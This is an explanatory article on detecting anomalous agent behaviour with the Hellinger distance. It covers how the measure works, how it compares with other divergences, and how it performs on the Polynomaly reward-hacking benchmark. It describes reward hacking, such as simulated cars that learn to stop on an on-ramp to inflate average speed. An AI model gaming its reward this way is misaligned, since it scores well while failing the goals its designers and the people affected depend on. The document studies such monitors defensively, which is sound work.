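# Detecting Anomalous Agent Actions with the Hellinger Distance

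## What counts as an anomalous action, and what is compared with what?

Anomaly detection means finding data that differ substantially from what is normal. For an agent, which is any program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do, this means comparing its choices with an expected pattern and raising an alarm when the two differ too much. One way to measure the difference is the Hellinger distance between two sets of probabilities, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no outcome in common. Researchers have used it on simulated traffic, planning programs and mobile robots. Anomaly detection had little formal treatment in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, before Müller, Illium and colleagues took what they describe as a first step in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

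*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes agents trained to drive simulated cars that join a busy highway from an on-ramp. The aim was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of the traffic. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake for merging cars, but average commute time also rose because the cars on the ramp stayed there. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the given reward while doing badly on what the designers wanted. Someone watching only the reward would have seen an improvement, but the change is visible in the actions, because the larger agents stop the car where the smaller ones merge.

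### Agents, policies and baselines

The *state* is the situation in which the agent acts. On the ramp, the agent can observe only the position and speed of its own car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. An *action* is what the agent does next, here an acceleration. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action, and it gives every action a probability in each state. A *rollout* is one run of a policy from start to end, which took 270 steps in the traffic simulations.

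The phrase *action distribution* has two uses. Pan and colleagues also trained agents to manage a simulated epidemic by tightening, relaxing or keeping the social-distancing rules. On a day when positive tests are rising, a policy might give these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Those numbers are its action distribution in that state. The phrase can also refer to counts of actions over a stretch of behaviour, such as tightening the rules on 10 days out of 200. These counts leave out the state in which the agent took each action. An agent that tightens when infections rise and one that tightens when they fall could therefore have identical counts over a whole rollout, although their probabilities are far apart in almost any single state.

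Often the agent cannot observe the state that matters. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2020) uses a standard test problem called Tiger, in which an agent faces two doors, one with a treasure behind it and one with a tiger. The agent may listen before opening a door, but 15% of the time it hears the tiger from the wrong side. Its *belief* is the probability it assigns to each possible hidden state. If it starts with no information and hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "tiger on the left" is 0.85, and a second sound from the left raises that to about 0.97. Because the agent cannot observe the state, its policy maps beliefs to actions.

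The *baseline* is whatever describes expected behaviour. In the traffic and epidemic experiments, it is a *trusted policy*, one that people have checked and found acceptable. It can also be a rule written by an expert or a record of normal runs. None of these stays valid forever, because the environment and normal behaviour tend to change over time. Müller and colleagues name this non-stationarity as one of the main problems for future research in the field.

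### Four comparisons

Detectors differ in what they compare with the baseline, and that choice depends largely on how much of the agent's internal workings the operator can observe.

An operator with full access to two policies can give both the same state and compare their action distributions. Pan and colleagues ran the policy under test and, at regular intervals (every ten steps in traffic, every step in the epidemic), computed the squared Hellinger distance between its action distribution and the trusted policy's for the same state. A large value means that the trusted policy would probably have acted differently. This is the most direct of the four comparisons and also the most demanding, since it requires a trusted policy for the same task, the probabilities inside both policies, and rollouts of the policy under test to supply the states. The trusted policy therefore has to give probabilities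 for situations it might never have reached by itself, such as a car that has been standing on the ramp for minutes, and it is unclear how meaningful those probabilities are.

Some agents have no action probabilities to compare. Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), the planner that Mazzi and colleagues studied, simulates possible futures at each step and picks one action, without ever writing out a complete policy. Mazzi and colleagues therefore check whether the agent's belief justified the action it took. In their running example, a robot chooses among three speeds on a path whose segments may be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. An expert writes a rule with blanks, such as "go fast if the segment is clear with probability at least *x*, or heavily obstructed with probability at most *y*". A solver fills in the blanks so that the rule fits as many recorded decisions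 as possible, in one instance with *x* = 0.945 and *y* = 0.07. A robot that goes fast when its belief is 0.38 clear, 0.31 light and 0.31 heavy breaks this rule. To measure how badly, the program generates random beliefs that satisfy the rule and takes the unsquared Hellinger distance from the robot's belief to the nearest of them.

This method needs a log of the agent's beliefs and actions, and a person who knows the task well enough to write the rule. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) applies the same measurement while the planner is running, accepting a belief outside the rule only if it is close to it.

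An outside observer may see only an agent's actions, not its policy or beliefs. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023), the observers are the agent's team-mates. Each trains a neural network to predict a team-mate's action probabilities from its own observations, then checks which action the team-mate takes. The score for one step is the logarithm of the predicted probability of that action divided by the highest probability in the prediction. Suppose the prediction is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The most likely action scores 0 and the least likely scores about −1.8. If the prediction is nearly flat, say 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, even the least likely action scores only −0.09, which reflects the observer's lack of a firm expectation. One action is weak evidence, so the method averages the score over many steps. It does not use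 the Hellinger distance, and low scores rather than high ones indicate suspicious behaviour. For continuous actions such as steering or acceleration, *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) replaces the list of probabilities with a predicted bell curve.

A baseline of this kind does not require a simulator. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) learns its baseline from logs of normal decisions alone, without the reward or any contact with the environment. It uses the logs to estimate how good each action is in each state, then checks whether new decisions pick the best action and whether the agent's position improves over time.

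The remaining comparison is between a *window*, the most recent stretch of behaviour, and records of normal runs. In *HMMs for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Robots*, Azzalini, Castellini and colleagues (2020) applied it to a boat that monitors water quality on Lake Garda. They fitted a hidden Markov model to one day's readings that an expert had certified as normal. The model sorts the readings into a few recurring modes and records the typical spread of values in each. The boat had three modes, corresponding to its directions of travel along its route. During a later run, the detector takes the last 50 readings, one per second, finds their most common mode, and computes the squared Hellinger distance between the recent and normal readings in that mode.

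This method needs only sensor data and one good run, so it can be used on machines whose software nobody can inspect. However, heading, speed and propeller power depend on both the agent's choices and the world around it, so a strong current may look much like a bad decision. *Dynamic Bayesian Approach for decision-making in Ego-Things* (2020) uses a related scheme that measures the unsquared distance between the states a model predicts and the evidence from the sensors. Windows can also consist of actions alone. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) describes a detector for video-game agents that estimates how often one action follows another and looks for unusual sequences.

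### Scores, thresholds and alarms

Whatever it compares, a detector produces an *anomaly score*, normally a number that is higher the further the behaviour lies from the baseline. It raises an alarm when the score passes a *threshold*. The alarm is true if the behaviour was anomalous and false if it was acceptable. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 actions, of which 20 are anomalous (the figures are invented):

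| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal | 34 | 946 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, 16 out of 50 or 32%. *Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of anomalies caught, 16 out of 20 or 80%. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 0.46. It is high only when precision and recall are both high. The false positive rate is the share of normal actions that set off an alarm, 34 out of 980 or 3.5%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 96.2%, but it is close to useless here because a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 98%.

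Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but produces more false alarms. The *ROC curve* plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, the *AUROC*, is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. If two bad policies score 0.4 and 0.2 and three good ones score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the bad policy scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Scoring at random would give 50% on average.

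Because the AUROC doesn't account for how rare anomalies are, it can greatly overstate how well a detector works. Mazzi and colleagues ran isolation forest, a general-purpose anomaly detector, on Tiger decisions of which only about four in ten thousand were wrong. Its AUROC was 96.4%. At its best setting, which flags roughly one decision in a hundred, its accuracy was 99.0% but its F1 score was only 0.020. That setting produces about a hundred flags for every four errors, so at most about 4% of the flags can be correct.

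The unit of counting also affects what a false positive rate means. Mazzi and colleagues count single decisions, Kazari and colleagues count whole episodes, and Pan and colleagues count whole policies, of which they had between 10 and 23 in each task. A false positive rate of 1% per decision would mean about 35 false alarms in a record of 3,500 robot decisions, while at 1% per policy a reviewer would hardly ever see one. The F1 scores in Pan and colleagues are the highest over all possible thresholds, so they describe a detector whose threshold was chosen in hindsight.

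### Anomalous does not mean harmful

An anomaly is any departure from the baseline, whether or not it is bad. Azzalini and colleagues also tested their method on a robot that looks for an elderly person in a home and delivers reminders. An expert labelled four of the 149 runs as anomalous, and the detector found all four. In one, the robot parked too close to the furniture and got stuck. In another, it moved faster than usual. In the other two, the person was not in the expected place, so the robot changed its path to reach them, as its owners would presumably want.

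Something other than the agent's decisions can also cause a departure. Castellini, Morasso and Farinelli (2023), in *HMM-based anomaly interpretation for intelligent robots in Industry 4.0*, traced a factory robot's odd movement to a window that had given its laser scanner a wrong reading. Wang and colleagues give the example of a ship that leaves the usual route, perhaps because of bad weather. Sometimes the baseline is wrong. Mazzi and colleagues point out that a decision may break an expert's rule because the expert's knowledge was imprecise. An anomaly can also be missed, because any disturbance in the normal record will count as normal when it recurs.

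A departure from the trusted policy can be an improvement. Pan and colleagues describe their trusted policy as "acceptable (but not maximal)", so a better policy will differ from it just as a worse one does. In one of their experiments, on the video game Riverraid, they rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the real goal was the game score. Larger agents typically flew more skilfully, shot less, survived much longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. Pan and colleagues did not run their detectors on this game, but a monitor that used a small agent as its baseline could reasonably have flagged the larger agents as anomalous.

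Researchers disagree about which departures a detector should catch. The review *Anomaly Detection Methods in Autonomous Robotic Missions* found differing views of what an anomaly is and how it relates to a fault, and the labels in the experiments differ accordingly. Pan and colleagues labeled a policy problematic when its true reward was low. The expert in the home-robot study labeled a run anomalous when its path or speed was unusual, so the alarms on the two harmless detours counted as successes. They would very likely have counted as false alarms if the labels had been based on results.

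## What does the Hellinger distance measure, and how does it differ from other divergences?

To raise an alarm, a detector has to reduce two sets of probabilities to one score. The Hellinger distance does this by comparing the square roots of the probabilities. It is named after Ernst Hellinger, who introduced the integral behind it in 1909. Statisticians took it up in the 1940s, and *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (2002) reviews it among ten important measures of this kind. In 2020, Azzalini and colleagues applied it to autonomous robots, which they describe as a novel application. Two of them, Castellini and Farinelli, used it again with Mazzi on planners, and Pan and colleagues applied it to trained policies in 2022.

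### Definition

In this invented example, a robot can drive at 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 metres per second. In one state, its trusted policy gives these speeds the baseline probabilities *q* = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0). The policy under test gives them the observed probabilities *p* = (0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10).

The square roots of the baseline probabilities are 0.837, 0.447, 0.316 and 0, and those of the observed probabilities are 0.707, 0.447, 0.447 and 0.316. Probabilities add up to 1, so the squares of these roots do too, and each list is therefore a point on a sphere of radius 1. The Hellinger distance is the length of the straight line between the two points, divided by √2 so that it cannot exceed 1:

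H = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The squared Hellinger distance, H², is the same quantity without the outer square root. Multiplying out the bracket gives ½ (Σpᵢ + Σqᵢ − 2Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)), and since both sets of probabilities sum to 1, this simplifies to

H² = 1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

For the robot, the sum is 0.592 + 0.200 + 0.141 + 0 = 0.933, so H² = 0.067 and H = 0.259. Statisticians call the sum the affinity, or Bhattacharyya coefficient. Affinities multiply across independent observations, so it is easy to estimate how many observations it takes to tell two distributions apart.

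Both forms run from 0 to 1, and both are symmetric, so it doesn't matter which distribution is the baseline. Only the unsquared form is a metric, because the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Suppose one policy always turns left, a second turns left half the time, and a third always turns right. The squared distance (H²) from the second policy to each of the others is 0.293. These add up to 0.586, which is less than the squared distance of 1 between the first and third. The unsquared distances are 0.541 each and add up to 1.082, which is more than the unsquared distance of 1 between the first and third.

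This matters when an operator keeps replacing the baseline. If each of ten successive versions of a policy is within H = 0.05 of the one before in a given state, the last is at most 0.5 from the original in that state. An operator who added up the squared distances would get at most 0.025, even though the true squared distance between the original and the last version could be about 0.24.

### New and rare actions

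The four speeds contribute very unequally to the robot's total H². The fall from 0.70 to 0.50 in the slowest speed contributes 0.008, and the rise from 0.10 to 0.20 in the third contributes 0.009. The new top speed, which the robot uses one time in ten, contributes 0.050, about three-quarters of the total.

A new action of probability *e* adds *e*/2 to H², because its term in the sum is ½(√*e* − 0)². A change of the same size in a common action adds far less. Suppose a baseline splits its probability equally between two actions. If a policy shifts one percentage point from one to the other, H² is 0.00005. If it instead takes that point equally from both and gives it to a new action, H² is 0.005, a hundred times as much.

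Only rare actions can cause such a gap. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) proves that when every outcome has a probability of at least *c* under both distributions, H² is at most TV²/(2*c*). Here TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Both changes in the two-action example have a TV of 0.01. In the first, every action in use has a probability of at least 0.49, so H² is at most about 0.0001. In the second, *c* is 0, so this bound doesn't apply.

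This sensitivity is mostly useful in a monitor, because an action that the trusted policy would never take is often the one the operator most wants to know about. It is less useful when the distributions are counts of actions. In a window of 50 actions, a single action missing from the baseline record gives H = 0.10 even if everything else matches perfectly, and that action may be missing only because it is rare in normal runs.

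The score also doesn't show whether an action is new. If the probabilities of two actions change from 0.5 each to 0.836 and 0.164, H² is 0.067, the same as for the robot's change, even though neither action is new. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) states the general point that a distance below the maximum does not imply that either distribution covers all the outcomes of the other. To find out whether there was a new action, an operator has to look at the separate terms of the sum.

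The score also depends on how the log groups actions. If the robot's software recorded both of the higher speeds as "fast", the lists would be 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 against 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and H² would fall from 0.067 to 0.035. Merging categories can never increase the distance. Pooling states can also lower the score, because the H² between two pooled distributions is at most the average of the H² values in the separate states, provided both pools weight the states equally. For example, two epidemic agents that tighten the rules equally often but at opposite times can have an H² near 1 on any given day and 0 over the whole rollout.

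### Total variation, Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon

Several other measures could do the same job. For the robot they give very different numbers:

| Measure | Value for the robot | Possible values | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger, H² | 0.067 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Hellinger, H | 0.259 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.052 nats | 0 to 0.693 nats | Yes |
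| Kullback–Leibler, observed to baseline | Infinite | 0 to infinity | No |
| Kullback–Leibler, baseline to observed | 0.166 nats | 0 to infinity | No |

*Total variation* is the easiest to interpret. It is the largest change in probability for any set of actions, so a value of 0.20 means that the probability of any set of speeds has changed by at most 20 percentage points. The new top speed accounts for a quarter of the total variation but three-quarters of H².

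The two measures limit each other. The difference between two square roots is never larger than their sum, so (√p − √q)² is at most |√p − √q| × (√p + √q), which equals |p − q|. Adding this up over all actions shows that H² is at most TV. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (2020) derives this and a limit in the other direction, and together they give

H² ≤ TV ≤ √2 · H

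For the robot, this is 0.067 ≤ 0.20 ≤ 0.366. The upper bound helps interpret a score. If H is 0.1, no event's probability can have changed by more than about 14 percentage points.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average, under one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. From observed to baseline it is infinite, because the robot's top speed has probability 0.10 in the observed distribution and 0 in the baseline. It would also be infinite if the robot used that speed once in a million decisions, so an alarm based on it would respond identically to both cases. From baseline to observed, the top speed adds nothing to the sum because the baseline never uses it, and the divergence is an unremarkable 0.166 nats.

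A neural network policy usually assigns every action at least a tiny probability, which keeps the KL divergence finite but doesn't make it stable. If the baseline gave the top speed a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence from observed to baseline would be 1.12 nats. At one in a trillion, it would be 2.50 nats, even though the difference between the two baselines has no practical importance. H² is 0.067 in both cases.

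*The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (Kaji, 2026) gives bounds that relate the two measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is always at least 2H², so a small divergence guarantees a small Hellinger distance. The divergence can be large, however, even when the Hellinger distance is small. It can exceed 6H² only because of outcomes that are more than four times as likely under the first distribution as under the second, and the excess is at most those outcomes' contribution to the average. (Any fixed number above one would work in place of four, with different constants.) From baseline to observed, the robot's largest ratio is 0.70 to 0.50, or 1.4, so the divergence must lie between 0.134 and 0.402. From observed to baseline, the ratio for the top speed alone is above four, so the divergence is not guaranteed to stay below 6H².

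Azzalini and colleagues chose the Hellinger distance over Kullback–Leibler largely for this reason. They wanted to compare whole statistical models of a robot's behaviour, and an existing formula for this added several Kullback–Leibler terms and logarithms of ratios. Each part could grow without limit and at a different rate, which made the total hard to interpret and a threshold hard to choose.

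The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. Any action that either policy uses has a nonzero probability in that average, so the result is always finite. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693 nats, and its square root is a metric. A new action of probability *e* adds *e*/2 of that maximum, the same share as with H², and the two measures are almost equal when the distributions differ only slightly. There is therefore little reason in theory to prefer one to the other. In practice, detectors based on the average of each measure had identical AUROCs on three of Pan and colleagues' five tasks, and the Hellinger version did better on the other two.

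### Continuous actions

Steering angles and accelerations do not come in a short list, so the sum over actions becomes an integral over all possible values. Policies for such actions often produce a bell curve (a normal, or Gaussian, distribution), and for two bell curves the integral has an exact solution. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂,

H² = 1 − √( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) )

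The square root compares the spreads of the two curves, and the exponential compares their means. When the spreads are equal, the square root is 1, so H² = 1 − exp(−*d*²/8), where *d* is the shift in the mean measured in standard deviations. Suppose a trusted driving policy picks accelerations with a mean of 0.5 metres per second squared and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the policy under test has a mean of 0.9 and the same spread. The shift is two standard deviations, so H² = 1 − exp(−0.5) = 0.393 and H = 0.627.

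A shift of half a standard deviation gives an H² of 0.031, a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.118, and a shift of four gives 0.865. The curve then flattens because the score is bounded, reaching 0.989 at six standard deviations and more than 0.9999 at ten. Beyond about six, the distance hardly distinguishes a large shift from an enormous one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is *d*²/2 here, continues to grow, from 18 at six standard deviations to 50 at ten.

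The Hellinger distance also increases when only the spread changes. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation halves, H² is 0.106. A policy whose distribution has only narrowed around the same acceleration can therefore score almost as high as one whose mean has shifted by a full standard deviation.

Azzalini and colleagues use the formula for several measurements at once, whose matrices also record how the measurements vary together. When the measurements are independent and their spreads are unchanged, the squared shifts add up, so four sensor readings that each shift by one standard deviation give the same H² as one reading that shifts by two, 0.393. Small changes across many sensors can therefore produce a high score, and a threshold chosen for one set of sensors will not carry over to another.

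### Similar actions

The Hellinger distance does not depend on how close two actions are. Suppose that a trusted policy always steers at 10.0 degrees and another always steers at 10.1. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so H = 1. A policy that always steered at 40 degrees in the opposite direction would also be at H = 1 from the trusted policy.

Squared Hellinger, total variation, Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon are all *f-divergences*. An f-divergence applies a fixed function to the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome, then takes an average. Only the ratios enter the calculation, so exchanging the labels of the actions does not change the result.

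The *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, takes account of how far apart the actions are. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.1 degrees for the two steering policies and 50 degrees for the pair on opposite sides. As *Distances between probability distributions of different dimensions* (2020) notes, no Wasserstein distance can be expressed as an f-divergence, so choosing a different f-divergence will not solve the problem.

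The robot's Wasserstein distance is 0.25 metres per second. If its new top speed were 10 metres per second instead of 2, the Wasserstein distance would rise to 1.05, while H² would stay at 0.067. An operator worried about collisions would want a score that reflects this difference. But the Wasserstein distance requires a distance between every pair of actions, and many sets of actions have no natural one. In the Tiger problem, it is hard to say how far listening is from opening the left door. The Wasserstein distance also barely increases when a new action is close to a familiar one, even if the new action lies just beyond a safety limit.

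Bell curves always overlap a little, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, the gap between 10.0 and 10.1 degrees gives an H² of only 0.001. With a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, the same gap is ten standard deviations wide and H² is practically 1. The more consistently two policies act, the closer a trivial difference between them brings the distance to 1. Rounding can have the same effect. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues rounded their cars' accelerations to multiples of a fixed step. If one policy always chose one multiple and another always chose the next, the distance between them would be 1, however small the step.

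### Squared or unsquared

Notation varies between papers, and the same symbol can stand for different quantities. Pan and colleagues use "Hellinger" for the squared distance, while Mazzi and colleagues write H² for the unsquared distance. Many statisticians, including Kaji, leave out the factor of ½, so their squared distance is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2.

| Source | Symbol | Quantity | Maximum | Value for the robot |
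|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Hellinger(P, Q) | Squared | 1 | 0.067 |
| Mazzi and colleagues | H² | Unsquared | 1 | 0.259 |
| Azzalini and colleagues, for sensor readings | H² | Squared | 1 | 0.067 |
| Kaji | h | Unsquared, without ½ | 1.414 | 0.366 |
| *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* | H² | Squared, without ½ | 2 | 0.134 |

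A threshold of 0.1 therefore means little unless we know whether it applies to H or H². The robot would set off an alarm only if the threshold applied to H. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, H reaches 0.1 when the means differ by 0.28 standard deviations, and H² reaches 0.1 when they differ by 0.92. If the only change is a new action that takes probability proportionally from the old ones, H reaches 0.1 when the new action has a probability of about 2%, and H² when it has about 19%.

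Mazzi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 on the robot that chooses among three speeds. They flagged four decisions, with scores of 0.3526, 0.3090, 0.1717 and 0.1389. The squares of these scores are 0.124, 0.095, 0.029 and 0.019, so a reader who took the symbol H² literally and reimplemented the detector with the squared formula would flag only the first decision. That decision also confirms that the reported scores are unsquared. The robot went fast with a belief of 0.335 clear, 0.331 lightly obstructed and 0.334 heavily obstructed, and the smallest change that would satisfy the rule lowers the heavily obstructed value to 0.013. The resulting belief is at a distance of H = 0.351, or H² = 0.123. The reported score is just above this value of H, as expected from a program that searches among random beliefs.

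Squaring the Hellinger distance H doesn't change which of two pairs of distributions is further apart, but it can change the ranking when distances are averaged. Suppose one policy matches the baseline on half its steps and has an H² of 0.5 on the rest, while another has an H² of 0.2 on every step. The first is further from the baseline by average H² (0.25 against 0.20), but the second is further by average H (0.447 against 0.354). Pan and colleagues averaged H², which gives more weight to a few large departures than to many small ones, so a detector that averaged H might rank the same policies differently.

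Azzalini and colleagues use both the squared and unsquared forms to compare a model of normal behaviour with a model of a later run. For each of the robot's modes, they add half the squared distance between its typical readings in the two models to half the unsquared distance between its probabilities of moving to each mode next. Both distances lie between 0 and 1, so the total does too, but squaring gives the readings less weight. If the readings and the moves had each changed by as much as the speeds in the robot example, the readings would contribute 0.067 before halving and the moves 0.259, nearly four times as much. This ratio grows as the changes get smaller.

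## Can it tell a reward-hacking policy from an acceptable one?

It can to some extent, but there is rather little evidence. Pan and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 with Polynomaly, a benchmark of 74 trained policies for simulated traffic and a simulated epidemic, 38 of them labelled problematic. A detector that averaged the squared Hellinger distance from a trusted policy had AUROCs between 55.4% and 88.9% on the five subtasks, where 50% is chance. The 88.9% came from a subtask with only three acceptable policies.

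### Sudden changes in behaviour

The benchmark grew out of a pattern that Pan and colleagues noticed while training agents of different sizes. In several experiments, the true reward held up until the network reached a certain size, then fell sharply as the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions. The car that stops on the ramp is an example, since it fails to merge at all while the smaller agents' cars still merge. Developers could watch a gradual decline and stop in time, but testing only the smaller networks would have given them no reason to expect a sudden drop.

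Measuring the true reward would expose the problem, but outside a simulator it may be available late or not at all. A traffic authority can read average speed from road sensors within minutes, but to measure commute times it has to follow individual cars through the whole network. In Polynomaly, the detector therefore receives a trusted policy instead of the true reward. It must classify each policy as a whole as acceptable or problematic.

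### The policies and their labels

Three of the subtasks use the highway on-ramp, one uses a road that narrows to fewer lanes, and one uses the epidemic. In each, the agents trained on a *proxy*, a stand-in reward that differs from the true one. Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in a proxy:

- *Misweighting* gives the right goals the wrong importance, for example by penalising hard acceleration too lightly.
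- *Ontological* errors put a different quantity in place of the intended one, such as average speed in place of commute time. The epidemic proxy, which left out the political cost of restrictions, also falls under this heading.
- *Scope* errors measure the right thing over too small an area, such as speed on the highway but not on the local streets.

Pan and colleagues averaged each policy's true reward over 5 to 32 rollouts. One author then compared the results and labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous, and the benchmark kept only the first two groups. Because only one person did the labelling, we can't know how often a second would have disagreed. Leaving out the ambiguous policies also makes the task easier than an operator's real job, because a detector is most likely to err on borderline cases.

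The trusted policy in each subtask was a small or medium-sized network. This was a natural choice because smaller networks had earned a reasonable true reward without hacking, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. The policies under test differed mainly in size, and the larger ones were more likely to hack. Larger networks may also differ from the trusted one in many harmless ways, such as choosing accelerations more consistently, so distance from the trusted policy could partly measure size. A detector that ranked policies only by their number of parameters would help check this, but the published baselines do not include one.

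### How the detector computes a score

The detector runs the policy under test 5 times in traffic or 32 times in the epidemic and measures its distance from the trusted policy in the states it reaches. In traffic, it measures every ten steps, which gives about 135 distances across the five rollouts. In the epidemic, it measures at each of a rollout's 200 steps, which gives 6,400 distances across the 32 rollouts. The detector then scores the policy by either the mean of these distances or their range (the highest minus the lowest).

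Suppose that on one day of the epidemic, the trusted policy has a 0.6 probability of tightening the rules, 0.1 of relaxing them and 0.3 of keeping them unchanged. For the policy under test, these probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The squared distance for that day is 0.165. The detector calculates this for every day of every rollout, then takes the mean or the range.

The paper is not entirely clear about where the action distributions come from. Its main text refers to "empirical action distributions" generated from rollouts, which suggests frequencies of sampled actions, but the appendix describes taking the distributions from the policies themselves. The difference matters for reproducing the detector because sampling adds noise. If two identical policies both had the probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the detector estimated each from 32 sampled actions, the squared distance between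 the estimates would average about 0.017 instead of 0. This noise would raise the mean by a similar amount for many policies, so it would have little effect on a ranking by the mean. It would affect the range more, because the range depends on the most extreme values, and a few unlucky samples among thousands can produce those. Reading the probabilities directly from the networks avoids this noise.

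### Mean or range

Pan and colleagues reported results for three detectors: the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean squared Hellinger distance and the range of the squared Hellinger distance.

| Subtask | Problematic | Acceptable | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger (H²) | Range Hellinger (H²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighting | 7 | 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, scope | 9 | 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
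| Merging, ontological | 7 | 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing road, misweighting | 9 | 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, ontological | 6 | 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The mean detector did better on three subtasks and the range detector on the other two. On the epidemic subtask, the range detector reached an AUROC of 88.1%, compared with 59.5% for the mean detector.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Over a 200-day epidemic, one policy behaves almost exactly like the trusted policy, with an H² of 0.01, except for ten days when it does something drastic and H² is 0.90. Another policy is harmless but has slightly different habits, so its H² alternates between 0.05 and 0.15. The mean is about 0.055 for the drastic policy and 0.10 for the harmless one, which wrongly ranks the harmless policy as more anomalous. The range ranks them correctly, at 0.89 and 0.10. Averaging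 over a long rollout dilutes a brief, sharp departure, which matters because an epidemic policy may well do its damage in a few decisions about when to tighten or relax restrictions.

The range, by contrast, can miss a constant departure. A policy whose H² is 0.80 every day has a mean of 0.80 but a range of 0, so a detector based on the range would rank it as the most normal policy. The maximum distance would catch both brief and constant departures but, like the range, would be sensitive to a single odd state.

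It is less clear why the range also did better on the merging subtask with the ontological error. In that subtask, cars stop on the ramp and stay there, which looks like a lasting departure and should favour the mean. Perhaps when a car has stood still for minutes, the trusted policy gives probabilities that happen to agree with stopping for part of the time. Checking this would require the distances at individual steps. Without them, the explanation based on brief departures fits the epidemic result but is hardly a rule for choosing between the two scores.

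The choice between Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon made less difference. Where the two means disagreed, the Hellinger detector did better by 2.7 percentage points on the merging subtask with the ontological error and by 14.3 in the epidemic. The Jensen–Shannon result in the epidemic was below chance, meaning that acceptable policies tended to score higher than problematic ones. Even the larger gap involves very few policies, as the next calculation shows.

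### How much evidence is this?

The misweighted merging subtask has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which gives 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. The AUROC of 81.0% means that the detector ranked 17 of these pairs correctly, and one more would have raised it to 85.7%. The epidemic subtask has 42 such pairs, drawn from 13 policies. The mean Hellinger detector ranked 25 of them correctly and the Jensen–Shannon detector 19, so the 14.3-point gap between the two is a difference of six pairs.

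With so few policies, a detector could do well by luck. There are 120 ways to place three acceptable policies in a ranking of ten, and 11 of them give at least 17 correct pairs, so a detector that assigned scores at random would match or beat the 81.0% about 9% of the time. The chance is about 3% for the 88.9% on the narrowing road, and about 1% for the range's 88.1% in the epidemic, which is 37 of 42 pairs. That last result is the most striking of the 15 figures in the table. If all 15 were random, the chance of at least one result this striking could be as high as 17%.

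Pooling the subtasks gives 265 pairs and a firmer answer. The mean Jensen–Shannon detector ordered 166 pairs correctly (63%), the mean Hellinger detector 175 (66%) and the range 189 (71%). Random scores would order at least 175 correctly only about 2% of the time, so there was probably a real, though modest, signal. The 2% figure somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats the policies as independent, and two networks of nearly the same size, trained on the same proxy, are likely to have learned similar behaviour.

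The F1 scores need even more care, because in five of the 15 cases the best score that Pan and colleagues could find with any threshold was no better than that of a detector that flags every policy. Such a detector has perfect recall, and its precision is the share of policies that are problematic. On the misweighted merging subtask, that share is 7 out of 10, which gives an F1 score of 0.824, exactly the maximum reported for all three detectors. Flagging everything gives 0.720 on the merging subtask with the scope error and 0.857 on the narrowing road, which are exactly the range detector's maxima on those two subtasks.

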